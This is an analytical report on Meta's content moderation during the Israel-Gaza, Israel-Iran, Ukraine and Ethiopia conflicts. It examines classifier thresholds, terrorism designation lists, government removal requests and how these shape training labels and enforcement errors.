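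These figures don't mean that Meta made a thousand mistakes about one side for every mistake about the other. People chose whether to write in, and supporters of Israel may have been reluctant to report to Human Rights Watch, which accuses the Israeli government of apartheid. The organisation says that its call for cases did reach Israel, but that the cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Its own researchers decided which posts were peaceful, and annotators with other politics might have judged some of them differently. Human Rights Watch also acknowledges that Meta left up a great deal of pro-Palestinian speech, and nobody can calculate an error rate from the cases without knowing the total number of posts.

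The sample also provides little evidence about the thresholds or the Arabic and Hebrew classifiers. Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, while Meta had lowered its thresholds for content from the region. If the removals had a common cause, it was something else, perhaps the rule against praising designated organisations, which applies worldwide and which Human Rights Watch names first among its explanations. The collection does establish that wrongful restrictions were numerous and varied, and that many users had no way to tell Meta about them.

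A BBC study published in December 2024 compared engagement (reactions, comments and shares) on news organisations' Facebook pages before and after 7 October 2023, and reported a steep fall for Palestinian outlets. The researchers chose the pages, so the study avoids the problem of relying on volunteers. But engagement is only an indirect sign of moderation. It falls when a platform shows posts to fewer people, and also when readers lose their internet connections, as people in Gaza repeatedly did. Attributing the fall to Meta would require knowing how often Facebook showed the posts to people who were online, and only Meta has those records.

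Arria (2026), in *Power & Pushback*, describes a new report of 3,520 cases of suppressed Palestine-related content on Meta's platforms. The cases include account suspensions, reduced visibility and content restrictions, according to The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026). The larger count makes it harder to dismiss the errors as isolated, but like the earlier count, it doesn't include the number of comparable posts that Meta left alone.

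### Antisemitic content

Jewish organisations have mostly complained that Meta removes too little. BSR reported that groups monitoring antisemitism in May 2021 had collected clear violations that Meta had neither detected nor removed, though BSR could not verify their data. In its own analysis, BSR pointed to moderators with too little cultural knowledge and to policy staff who did not know some of the languages in which the posts appeared, including smaller European ones. Meta could not say whether antisemitism had increased, because it recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target.

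BSR therefore recommended that Meta track attacks on particular groups, which would have provided evidence about anti-Arab and Islamophobic content as well. Meta was wary at first, citing the difficulty of measurement and the risk of profiling users, and was still exploring options in 2024. The following year, Meta (2025) dropped the idea, saying it lacked the resources and had other priorities. That decision left both Jewish and Palestinian organisations without the figures that could confirm or refute their complaints.

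The dispute has since moved to Meta's January 2025 decision to rely less on proactive enforcement against hateful content and more on user reports. Meta denies that this fuelled antisemitism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. In October 2026, CyberWell, a Tel Aviv group that monitors online antisemitism and is one of Meta's trusted partners, advised the Oversight Board on using language models in moderation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* discusses the need to interpret posts in context and criticises inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large audiences that repeatedly spread hate.

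Meta can remove too much pro-Palestinian speech and too little antisemitic speech at the same time. A model that reacts to words such as "Hamas" but misses allusions will delete a news report and leave up a coded slur. Changing the threshold would not fix both errors, but a model that handled context better could reduce both. The two groups of complainants therefore have more of a common interest than their public arguments suggest.

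### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta counted 16 of the 21 as fully implemented, up from 10 in the previous update. Four of the six additions were steps Meta had already taken by September 2022 and now counted differently. Only the other two reflected progress in the year to June 2025. Meta improved the channel through which trusted partners report urgent problems, and in November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

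The new routing addresses a weakness that BSR had identified in the events of May 2021, and Meta introduced it three and a half years after those events. It should reduce errors by human reviewers and, as their decisions become training data, by the classifiers too. Meta expects better accuracy but published no measurements in the update. Routing cannot help directly when no human sees a post, as with the hospital video. Meta also gave up on explaining strikes to users in more detail, and it had not completed its plan to publish figures on government requests.

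When Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025, Meta did not repeat its measures of October 2023. It activated its crisis protocol for Iran, and Israel had been under the protocol since the Hamas attack, but Meta told the Oversight Board that this led to no changes in its automated moderation systems. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* records that Meta reviewed the post in that case with its existing models and thresholds. Meta has not told the Board in either set of rulings whether the thresholds for Israel and Gaza had returned to their old level by then, so the existing thresholds may still have been the lowered ones.

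The Board criticised Meta in this case for doing too little. A page posing as a news source had posted an AI-generated video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. A classifier passed it to outside fact-checkers, who had more work than they could handle and never rated it. The Board wanted the video labelled rather than removed, and a lower removal threshold would not have produced a label.

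Fighting with Iran resumed on a larger scale in 2026. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) describes internal records of Israeli requests to take down particular posts and accounts. Meta granted some of these requests. The records do not concern the settings of Meta's classifiers.

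## Terrorism lists and government removal requests

A government can shape a classifier without contacting the engineers who build it, because its terrorist listings and removal requests can both end up as labels in the training data. Israel's requests during the 2026 war with Iran drew on both kinds of influence. Some concerned posts that cheered Iranian missile attacks, and Meta already listed the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian force that launches such missiles, as a dangerous organisation. Biddle points out that Meta has no such ban on praising the American or Israeli armed forces.

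### From the Treasury's list to Meta's

Facebook banned "organizations with a record of terrorist or violent criminal activity" in 2012, as alarm about online recruitment grew in the US Congress and the United Nations. It repeatedly refused to publish the list of names, which leaked in October 2021. The Intercept's *Revealed* reproduced the list along with internal instructions to moderators.

Facebook's list contained over 4,000 people and groups. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries carried the source note "SDGT", for Specially Designated Global Terrorist, a sanctions category the US Treasury has maintained since shortly after the September 2001 attacks. Many of these entries included passport and phone numbers that also appear in the Treasury's records, so Facebook's staff probably copied them from there. Other entries cited private firms that track extremists.

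Sanctions serve American foreign policy, and some of their targets are not violent. Facebook put the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and a British-based Palestinian aid fund in the same tier as al-Shabab, an armed Islamist group in Somalia. Taken literally, its rules would have treated a farmer who recommended an Iranian tractor as praising a terrorist organisation.

What other users could say about a listed group depended on its tier, under a system that Facebook introduced in June 2021.

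| Tier | Who was in it | What other users could say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Terrorist groups (70% of the tier), hate groups and criminal gangs | No praise or support, even for peaceful activities |
| 2 | Armed groups that mainly attack governments, including many Syrian factions | Praise for peaceful activities, but no substantive support |
| 3 | Groups that repeatedly use hate speech or seem close to violence, including American militias | Anything about the group |

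Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, objected that Facebook treated hundreds of mostly white right-wing militias lightly, while the entries it listed under terrorism were overwhelmingly Middle Eastern and South Asian. Facebook replied that it sorts groups by their behaviour. It said it had put more than 250 white supremacist groups in the highest tiers, whereas the UN, the EU and five national governments had together designated only 13.

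Neither the make-up of the list nor removal counts can settle this, because the groups may differ in how violent they are. A better test would compare groups that behaved similarly but were placed in different tiers. Patel thought the militias resembled the hate groups in Tier 1. Another critic, Ángel Díaz of UCLA, suspected that Facebook treated the militias more leniently because they had powerful allies on the American right. Facebook denied this, and the leaked documents do not record why it placed the militias in a different tier.

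### The legal duty that Meta pleads

Meta says that US law sometimes requires it, as an American company, to remove content about organisations under US sanctions. According to Biddle, legal scholars reply that sanctions law deals with material support and offers little or no basis for restricting political speech. The Century Foundation, an American research organisation, also writes that US law does not require platforms to remove terrorist content. The law and policy journal Just Security argued that Facebook should admit that it decides for itself whom to list.

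BSR had asked Meta to be more open about what the law requires, and Meta agreed only in part. Its human rights director, Sissons, explained in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that the company relies on its lawyers and the sanctions authorities to understand its obligations.

The legal argument is stronger for Meta's ban on accounts run by groups such as Hamas than for its limits on praising them. Meta provides Hamas with a service if it hosts a Hamas page, but when a teacher in Jordan praises a clinic that Hamas runs, the service goes to the teacher. On 29 December 2023, Meta also replaced its ban on "praise" of Tier 1 groups, which had covered speaking positively about them, with a narrower ban on "glorification", which includes defending their violence. It could hardly have done so if the law had required the broader ban.

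The old rule may reflect caution more than legal duty. Nobody outside Meta can be sure how a prosecutor would read the sanctions laws, and the risk of prosecution, like the fines discussed earlier, pushes a company to over-enforce even if no official asks it to.

### How praise becomes a training label

In 2021, the US government listed Hamas as a terrorist organization, and Facebook had it in Tier 1, where even praise for a group's peaceful work was a violation. Facebook's internal instructions defined praise to include anything that "seeks to make others think more positively" about a listed group. If a shopkeeper in Amman had written, "The Hamas clinic took good care of my son," an annotator following those instructions would have been right to label the comment a violation.

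Engineers then train a classifier on thousands of such examples. Each example contains the text and its label, but not the reasons that led from a sanctions decision to that label. The classifier can learn to treat "Hamas" beside approving words as a violation, and if too few of the examples are permitted posts, it may learn to flag the name alone. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta also trained its system using a list of terms associated with legally designated terrorist organisations. When another parent praises the clinic a year later, the system may remove the post within seconds, even though no American official has asked for that.

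The instructions allowed neutral and critical speech, such as stating a fact about a listed group's motives or dismissing a listed person as irrelevant. But a user who thought Facebook had listed someone wrongly could not write that they "stand behind" that person, because this counted as praise. The rule therefore restricted some speech that might have exposed mistakes in the list.

A moderator told The Intercept that colleagues struggled to recognise political speech and condemnation, both of which the policy allowed. Facebook compared moderators' decisions with one another, so each tried to guess what the majority or a quality reviewer would say. Labels produced this way would overstate how much the moderators agreed. A classifier trained on those labels could be too confident about the posts that people find hard to judge.

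The same documents allowed calls for violence against places "no smaller than a village", and gave "We should invade Libya" as an example. Facebook reasonably wanted people to be able to debate war and military strategy. But together the rules let a user call for the invasion of a country but not praise a listed group's clinic, which favours people whose side has a regular army over those whose side has a listed militia.

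Enforcement sometimes seems to have been stricter than the rule. Facebook listed the Oromo Liberation Army, an armed group in Ethiopia, as a violent non-state actor, a category whose peaceful activities users could praise. But some Oromo users said they could not even mention the group's name, according to Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021). If they were right, a classifier or keyword filter that reacted to the name could explain this, though nobody has published a test. Meta can also loosen the rule for a listed group, as it did for Ukraine's Azov Regiment.

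### The 77% figure

The best-known measurement of these systems comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021, but accounts of it differ. An Associated Press article, published by MPR News as *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), states that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The Century Foundation attributes the errors to classifiers, and writes that 77% of the content removed under Arabic counterterrorism classifiers was found on review to break no rule.

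The two versions differ in who made the errors and in what the 77% is a percentage of. The Century Foundation's version, in which 77 of every 100 posts that the system removed should have stayed up, is far more plausible. Taken literally, the Associated Press wording means that Facebook flagged 770,000 of every million harmless Arabic posts, which would have made the site almost unusable for Arabic speakers. The Century Foundation's figure is still terrible, but it does not measure how much Arabic speech Facebook removed. If the classifiers had taken down 1,000 posts out of a million, 770 of those removals would have been wrong, or less than 0.1% of all the posts.

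People and models may both have made the mistakes, and a company would fix the two kinds differently. The Associated Press describes reviewers who were mostly Moroccan, judged content in some 30 dialects and sometimes relied on Google Translate. A classifier trained on their decisions would repeat their errors.

A 77% error rate means that only 23% of the removed posts broke the rule, so if the classifiers' scores had been calibrated, the threshold for removal would have been 0.23 or lower. Facebook would then have been treating a wrongful removal as less than a third as bad as missing a post that broke the rule. More likely, the scores were much too high and the engineers did not realise how often the system was wrong. One of the documents contains a complaint about "a lot of false positives and a media backlash", so somebody at the company knew by the time it was written.

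Facebook also reported that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were mistakes. The error rate is probably higher among appealed removals than among all removals, since people appeal when they think the removal was wrong. The 77% figure covers only terrorism enforcement, where the list and the ban on praise did the most damage, which may explain why it is higher. Both figures predate the May 2021 war, and Meta has published no later equivalent.

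*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) examined 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators assessed each post. About 60% of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% personally thought the posts needed no moderation. The gap of about 11 points suggests that some annotators thought Facebook had applied its rules correctly but disagreed with the rules.

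Facebook's overall error rate cannbe estimated from this study, because users chose which deleted posts to submit and probably submitted the ones they found most unfair. All the annotators were also Arabs. Israeli annotators might well have judged the same posts more harshly, and comparing the two groups would have shown how much of the disagreement was political.

### Fingerprints shared between companies

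Platforms also act on terrorist content by recognising copies. A program reduces an image, video or document to a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and compares the hashes of new uploads with those in a database. The companies in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, share such a database, so one company's judgement can affect what people are able to post on several others.

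Platforms' lists of banned groups usually rely heavily on designations by the United States, the European Union or the United Nations, according to The Century Foundation. The fingerprints a small platform uses to detect content can therefore result from a government's decision, even if the platform has never compiled its own list.

Hash matching was first used against images of child sexual abuse, which nobody may post for any reason. Terrorist material is different, because a journalist may use a frame from a propaganda video to report on the group that made it. The frame has the same hash whoever posts it, so a system that removes every match will also remove the journalist's post, whereas a classifier might take the caption into account. The Century Foundation found no public data on how often sharing these hashes leads to wrongful removals.

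Tech Against Terrorism, a separate UN-backed partnership, alerts companies to terrorist content. In 2021–22 it sent alerts about almost 19,000 links, about 95% to Islamist content and 5% to far-right content. Companies removed 84% of the Islamist content and 61% of the far-right content. The Century Foundation suspects that lenient tiers like Meta's explain the gap. That is possible, but the alerts went to more than 150 companies with different rules, and the far-right links may have been on platforms that remove a smaller share of all reported content.

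### Shaheed and "From the River to the Sea"

The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr". Meta treated it as praise when a post applied it to someone on the list, and said that the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The rule is understandable, because armed groups honour their dead as martyrs to recruit. But Arabic speakers also use the word for people who die in many other ways, including civilians killed in air strikes, and a news report may use it out of convention. Magdy and colleagues note that, after a 2024 opinion from the Oversight Board, Meta lifted the ban that July except for posts that break its rules in some other way. Unless engineers also relabelled the old training examples, Meta's classifiers may have kept treating the word as a sign of a violation.

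The slogan "From the River to the Sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which contains Israel and the Palestinian territories. Some people use it to call for equal rights or a Palestinian state, and others use it to call for the destruction of Israel. The slogan is older than Hamas, which adopted it in its 2017 charter. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) concerned three Facebook posts from November 2023, one of which had about 8 million views and 951 reports. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave all three up.

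Meta argued that it could not infer a call for violence, or support for Hamas, from the slogan alone. Its staff had looked at posts with hashtags containing the slogan and found only a handful of violations, all for other reasons. The majority of the Board agreed and rejected any default rule favouring removal. It even opposed using the slogan as a signal to trigger review. A classifier learns from every word in its examples, so it would be hard to guarantee that the slogan doesn't affect its scores. Engineers would have to check whether adding the slogan to a harmless post raises the post's score, and retrain the model if it does.

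A minority of the Board thought the 7 October attack had changed what the slogan conveys. They wanted Meta to presume that it glorifies Hamas unless the user clearly signals otherwise. Many Jewish people would welcome such a rule because the slogan reminds them of the killings that day. Supporters of Palestinian rights would have to add a disclaimer to a slogan their movement has used for decades.

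Everyone on the Board agreed about the three posts, because each contained other signs of peaceful solidarity. Members disagreed about posts that contain the phrase and little else. An annotator following the majority's view would label such a post as permitted, while one following the minority's would label it a violation. The choice would affect many labels, since researchers working for the Board counted 82,082 uses in English on Facebook in the six months after the attack, up from 1,400 in the six months before. They found no posts that explicitly called for the death of Jewish people, but this is weak evidence about how people use the phrase because their data excluded anything Meta had already removed.

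Germany's interior ministry was stricter and designated the phrase a Hamas slogan. Under local law, German authorities asked Meta to restrict posts containing it. Meta blocked the posts in Germany but left them visible elsewhere.

### Requests under the platform's own rules

When a government asks a platform to apply the platform's own rules instead of local law, a removal takes effect worldwide. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, has long asked companies to remove posts "voluntarily" under their terms of service, without seeking a court order, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). In 2018 the unit sent more than 14,000 requests to Google and Facebook, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

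In April 2025 Drop Site News published leaked Meta data on government removal requests, in an article that Portside also ran as *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*. Since 7 October 2023, Meta had granted 94% of Israel's requests and removed more than 90,000 posts, taking an average of 30 seconds each. About 95% of Israel's requests fell under Meta's rules on terrorism or on violence and incitement. Egypt accounted for 21.1% of the targeted content, Jordan for 16.6% and the Palestinian territories for 15.6%. Users in Israel were the subject of 1.3% of the requests. By comparison, 63% of Malaysia's requests were about Malaysian content and 95% of Brazil's were about Brazilian content.

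Other authorities have had success rates similar to this 94%, which can look like automatic obedience. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) includes figures from London's Metropolitan Police, which asked platforms to review or remove drill, a kind of rap popular among young Black people in Britain.

| Who asked | Period | Share granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, all platforms | 2018 | 90% |
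| Israel, by its State Attorney's count | 2023 | 92% |
| Israel, Meta only, from the leaked data | From October 2023 | 94% |
| London police, all platforms | June 2021 to May 2022 | 89% (879 of 992) |
| London police, Meta only | June 2021 to May 2022 | 86% (24 of 28) |

A high success rate is justified if a government carefully selects posts that break the rules. Checking whether Israel did this would require reviewing a sample of the 90,000 posts without knowing who reported them, and no one outside Meta has done such a review.

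According to Drop Site, every Israeli request after 7 October contained the same text, which described the Hamas attack and cited Israeli laws but did not explain what was wrong with the posts. Each request covered 15 posts on average. Israel used the same language about 7 October in its requests during the Iran war. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Biddle that this suggests Israel does not expect careful review. A reviewer can judge a post without an explanation, but the requests lacked context that a government might usefully provide, such as the meaning of a local reference.

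The average of 30 seconds is ambiguous. If it measures the time a person spent on each post, the work would take one full-time reviewer 750 hours, or about 19 weeks, a fast but possible pace. If it measures the delay between a request and the removal, a machine almost certainly did the work. Drop Site's sources described automated removal. They said that people almost always review government requests, but that Meta had made an exception for the Israeli account's requests and removed those posts without human review.

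Meta (2025) strongly disputed the article, especially its accusations of bias against staff. It said it does not remove content merely because a government asks, but first checks the post against its own policies and, if the post breaks none, carries out a legal review and then human rights due diligence. Some evidence supports this. During the Iran war, Israel also lobbied for a blanket rule against images of war damage on its territory, to match its military censorship of the press, and a source told Biddle that Meta had so far declined.

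Government requests would make enforcement uneven even if the platform reviewed each one carefully, because the government chooses which posts get reviewed. If Meta judged every Israeli request correctly, it would still remove posts that praise Hamas more often than equally serious violations that no state had the staff or the wish to report.

Israel also has an advocate inside Meta: Jordana Cutler, the company's policy chief for Israel and the Jewish diaspora and a former adviser to Benjamin Netanyahu. She used internal channels to flag posts by a pro-Palestinian student group, according to The Intercept's *Meta’s Israel Policy Chief Tried to Suppress Pro-Palestinian Instagram Posts* (2024). Drop Site reported that in March 2025 she told employees to look for content about Ghassan Kanafani, a Palestinian novelist and spokesman for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine who died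 in a car bombing in 1972. The Popular Front became a designated terrorist group more than 25 years after his death, so a listing can bring suspicion on posts about a writer who died long before it.

India is one of the few countries to have had a dedicated representative at Meta. She resigned in 2020 after reports that she had lobbied for enforcement that favoured the ruling Hindu nationalist party. Both cases are evidence of political intent, but neither shows that anyone changed a classifier.

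### Whether the removals train later enforcement

Drop Site also claims that the Israeli requests will influence Meta's moderation far into the future, because the company feeds its decisions on them into the AI systems that judge other posts. This effect is well documented in the simplest case, copies of a removed post. In January 2022 the Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS), which it feared would provoke gang violence. Meta removed a clip from an Instagram account, decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat, and took down 52 more posts with the track. It also added the clip to a bank for automatic matching, which led to another 112 removals.

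The Oversight Board ruled that Meta lacked sufficient evidence of a threat and should have left the clip up. An ordinary reviewer had restored it when the user appealed, but the police wrote again and Meta removed it a second time. Chinx (OS) lost his account. One police force's mistaken concern about one song had led to 165 removals, without anyone having to train a classifier.

Matching cannot extend a removal decision to posts that merely express a similar opinion. That would require a classifier trained on the removals. Meta has said that its reviewers' decisions help train its technology, and Drop Site's sources say that the Israeli cases are also used for training, including those that no person reviewed. The claim is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of classifiers trained with and without these examples.

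Such training could distort a model even if every removal was correct, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 5% of the posts containing a certain slogan break the rules, and engineers draw a representative sample of 1,000 of these posts, with 50 violations. A government then reports 400 other posts with the slogan, and the platform rightly removes 376 of them, or 94%. If the engineers add all 400 to the training set, it has 426 violations among 1,400 posts, or about 30%. The classifier would then learn that posts with the slogan break the rules about six times as often as they really do. Engineers could correct for this by giving the reported posts less weight, if they knew which posts had been reported.

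The article's largest number does not establish the effect either. Meta's expanded automated enforcement acted on an estimated 38.8 million additional posts after 7 October, about 430 for each post removed at Israel's request. But Meta also lowered its removal thresholds for Israel and Gaza that October, and violent content surged. Either change would have increased automated removals without the requests. A source inside Meta offered another explanation, saying that when staff raised concerns about wrongful removals of pro-Palestinian posts, managers replied that they would rather remove too much than leave violations up. That preference would apply whether or not Israel had sent any requests.

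Meta would need good records to measure or correct the effect. In 2022 Sissons announced that the company would publish figures on content it removes under its own rules after government requests. In December 2025 Meta was still developing a consistent and reliable way to count these posts, and it attributed the delay partly to the many formats in which requests arrive. If the company cannot reliably identify the posts for a public report, its engineers would also struggle to separate them from the rest of the training data.

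## Ukraine and Ethiopia: an exemption in one war, no classifier in another

War can also lead a platform to loosen its rules. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Meta let Ukrainians write things about Russian soldiers that it would normally have deleted. In Ethiopia, where a civil war had begun in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, Meta tightened its rules instead. But it apparently had no hate speech classifier for any Ethiopian language when that war began.

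### What Meta permitted in Ukraine

The first exception concerned the Azov Regiment, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard that began as a volunteer militia and is notorious for the neo-Nazi ideology of many members. Facebook had kept Azov in the strictest tier of its list of dangerous organisations since 2019. The Intercept (2022) reported that in the week of the invasion, the company began to allow praise that dealt only with Azov's role in defending Ukraine or as part of the National Guard. Users could call its volunteers heroes but still could not praise its ideology or violence, and Azov itself still could not recruit or publish on Facebook. Moderators must have found the ban on praising violence hard to apply, since one of the company's examples of permitted praise was for Azov's six-hour defence of a town, which presumably involved violence.

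On 26 February, Meta told moderators to allow calls for the death of Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and for violence against Russians and Russian soldiers in the context of the invasion, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Reuters made this public on 10 March in an article carried by TechCentral. Users could call for violence against Russian soldiers, except prisoners of war, in 12 countries: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Estonia, Georgia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine. They could also call for the death of Putin or his Belarusian ally Alexander Lukashenko, unless the post named other targets or gave two signs of a credible plan, such as a place and a method. Meta still banned credible calls for violence against Russian civilians.

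Meta then narrowed the exemptions within days. The later dates below come from Al Arabiya's *Meta narrows guidance to restrict calls for assassination* (2022) and Paul and Vengattil of Reuters (2022).

| Date in 2022 | What Meta did |
| --- | --- |
| Week of 24 February | Allowed praise of Azov for defending Ukraine |
| 26 February | Allowed calls for Putin's death and for violence against Russian soldiers |
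| Early March | Allowed calls to remove or exclude Russians, at first in 12 countries and within a week only in Ukraine |
| 11 March | Limited the permission for violent speech to Ukraine |
| 13 March | Banned calls for the death of any head of state |
| End of March | Extended the remaining exemptions to 30 April |

The Intercept's *Facebook’s Ukraine-Russia Moderation Rules Prompt Cries of Double Standard* (2022) describes the last step differently. It reports that the exemptions expired in March and that a new memo let people in Ukraine call for national self-defence but banned hate towards Russian citizens. Both accounts rely on internal documents, and the extension may have taken the form of this memo.

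### Russia's reaction

Russia had already blocked Facebook on 4 March, after Meta restricted the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in the European Union at the request of Ukraine and other European governments. When Reuters revealed the exemptions, Russia's embassy in the United States demanded that Washington stop Meta's "extremist activities". Russia opened a criminal case the next day and blocked Instagram from 14 March.

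Brooking (2022), in *Meta Meets the Reality of War*, partly blames the first Reuters headline, which mentioned calls for violence against Russians but not that Meta allowed them only in the context of the invasion. About 60 million Russians had Instagram accounts, so blocking it without a pretext might have caused widespread anger. The headline let the Russian government present the block as a defence against hatred of Russians.

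Meta narrowed the exemptions twice within three days of the Reuters report. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, told staff that the second change would remove ambiguity. Brooking thinks Meta probably limited the permission to Ukraine to calm the Russian government and ethnic Russians elsewhere in Eastern Europe. The timing is consistent with that, but Meta was also facing bad publicity and a staff revolt, with 900 comments on one internal post about the changes. One employee wrote that the policy seemed to allow hate speech against "the 'right' people".

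### How an exemption reaches a classifier

The leaked instructions told human moderators which posts to leave up. A classifier trained under the old rule would keep removing the newly permitted posts until engineers intervened.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 Ukrainian posts score about 0.9 under the violence rule, above the threshold of 0.8. Under the old rule, 9,000 of them are violations, including 7,000 calls to kill Russian soldiers. Once Meta permits those 7,000, only 2,000 violations remain, so a post that scores 0.9 now has a 20% chance of being a violation. The classifier was well calibrated before the rule changed and is now badly calibrated, although the classifier itself is the same.

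Engineers could raise the threshold in Ukraine to 0.95. This would keep up the 8,000 permitted posts but also 2,000 real threats, some against neighbours or local politicians. They could instead exempt Ukrainian posts that mention Russian soldiers, but the filter would miss posts that use slang for them. Having people review high-scoring posts would be more accurate if the company had enough reviewers. Engineers could also relabel the old examples and retrain the model, but the exemption might expire before they finished. If the moderator were a language model, staff could simply add the exemption to the prompt, with its countries and expiry date. The published extracts from Meta's instructions don't show which method it used.

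The exemption also complicates later training, because in March 2022 the correct label for the same sentence depended on the day and the country. If engineers do not record both, the next classifier learns from contradictory examples. Meta revised its rules on the war more than half a dozen times in about a month. Moderators in the region could not keep up, so Meta temporarily stopped checking whether they applied the rules accurately. The moderators usually had less than 90 seconds per decision and sometimes received posts in Chechen, Kazakh or Kyrgyz, which they did not know. The labels from these weeks are probably worse than usual, though their effect on later classifiers is unknown.

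Limiting an exemption by country also produces odd results. Brooking points out that after 11 March, a Ukrainian could call for revenge on the Russian army from Ukraine but risked losing her account if she wrote the same words in a refugee camp in Poland.

Human reviewers also struggled with context. In April 2022, a journalist in Latvia posted a photograph of a body in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. The post compared the Russian army to the Nazis and quoted a Soviet war poem that urges readers to kill fascists. Two reviewers in turn judged it to be hate speech, and Meta restored it only after the Oversight Board chose the case. In *Russian poem* (2022), the Board read the post as a warning about cycles of violence. Meta told the Board that its special measures for Ukraine had played no part in the removal.

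### Pictures of air strikes

Meta also made exceptions for images. The Intercept's *Facebook Tells Moderators to Allow Graphic Images of Russian Airstrikes* describes seven occasions in 2022 on which the company told moderators not to delete graphic images of civilians killed in Russian attacks. The first, the day after the invasion, concerned a video from the city of Uman that showed internal organs. Meta normally banned such footage but kept this video up behind a warning screen. Some exceptions covered videos from the Ukrainian state, including a film that President Volodymyr Zelensky had shown to the US Congress.

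The Intercept found no similar instruction for Palestinian victims of Israeli attacks. During Israeli air strikes on Gaza that August, 7amleh counted nearly 90 removals and account suspensions related to the bombing. Meta removed a post mourning a five-year-old girl killed by an Israeli missile, and a video of people pulling bodies from rubble. A spokesperson said Meta had removed both posts under its policy on dangerous organisations, but did not respond when asked how they promoted terrorism.

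If Meta's answer is accurate, an exception for graphic images would not have kept either post up. The comparison would then show the effect of the terrorism list, which gives moderators a second reason to remove posts from Gaza but seldom applies to posts from Ukraine. The memos are better evidence of unequal attention, because they show staff examining individual Ukrainian videos and deciding to protect them. The Intercept did find one such memo about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which protected an image of an attack on an Israeli border police officer. The memos cannot show what share of graphic videos survived in each war.

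A general rule would have made most of these instructions unnecessary. In a 2022 case about a graphic video from Sudan, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta allow footage of dead bodies when people share it to document or raise awareness of human rights abuses. Such a rule would also protect witnesses in wars that nobody at Meta's headquarters is following, if automated systems could identify the posts it covered.

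### The self-defence argument

Meta's defenders can point to a legal difference between Ukraine and many other conflicts. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence, the UN General Assembly recognised the Russian invasion as unlawful on 2 March 2022, and the laws of war allow attacks on enemy combatants. The Oversight Board reasoned that speech calling for lawful violence raises different considerations from other violent speech, and urged Meta to account for unlawful invasions in its rules. Brooking makes a practical argument that, without an exemption, Meta would probably have needed automation to remove the huge volume of angry Ukrainian posts, and that Ukrainians could then hardly have discussed the war.

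These arguments justify less than Meta first permitted. They support allowing calls to fight Russian soldiers in the field, but not calls for violence against "Russians" in general, even in posts about the invasion, or calls to exclude Russians from a country.

Critics accept that Ukrainians needed protection but ask why others did not get it. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asked whether Yemenis could call for Saudis to leave their country, or Palestinians for Israelis to leave theirs. Meta did not answer when The Intercept asked whether it gave other populations similar leeway. York thinks the company's policies align with Western goals.

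Precedents partly support both arguments. Brooking found no sign that Meta had removed widespread calls by Afghans for violence against the Taliban in 2021, or by Iraqis against Islamic State in 2017. Facebook also let Iranians post "Death to Khamenei" for two weeks in 2021. These cases show that Ukraine was not unique, but all the targets were enemies of the United States, which fits York's theory. The 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan fits it less well, because users on both sides glorified violence against the other army and Meta acted only when posts dehumanised a whole people.

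A consistent rule would require someone to decide which side is the invader. Meta could rely on UN General Assembly votes instead of deciding itself, but that would not help people whose attacker has enough allies to avoid condemnation. Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on its Ukraine rules but later withdrew the request, citing safety and security concerns.

The Board was stricter in a 2022 case from Ethiopia. It upheld the removal of a post in which a ministry of Tigray's regional government called for killing soldiers who did not surrender. It cited the explicit wording, the speaker's official status and the page's roughly 260,000 followers. An official call to kill can become an order, which makes this case different from a post by an angry civilian in Kyiv.

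But Meta's rules were also stricter for ordinary Ethiopians. *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021) announced that Meta would remove calls to take up arms anywhere in the country, along with veiled threats such as saying a group will "pay the price". In Ukraine, Meta's memo protected people responding to Zelensky's call for civilians to take up arms. There is a good reason for the stricter rule, since a call to arms in a civil war can set neighbours against each other. But Eritrean troops also fought in Tigray, so some Tigrayans could have claimed to be resisting a foreign army.

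### Classifiers in Ethiopia and Myanmar

Meta knew from Myanmar what could happen when it failed to moderate a language properly. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, fled the country during a military campaign against them. Hatred of the Rohingya had spread on Facebook for years. The company admitted in 2018 that people had used the platform to incite offline violence (Barrett, 2022, *Facebook users in Ukraine can now post ‘Death to Putin’*).

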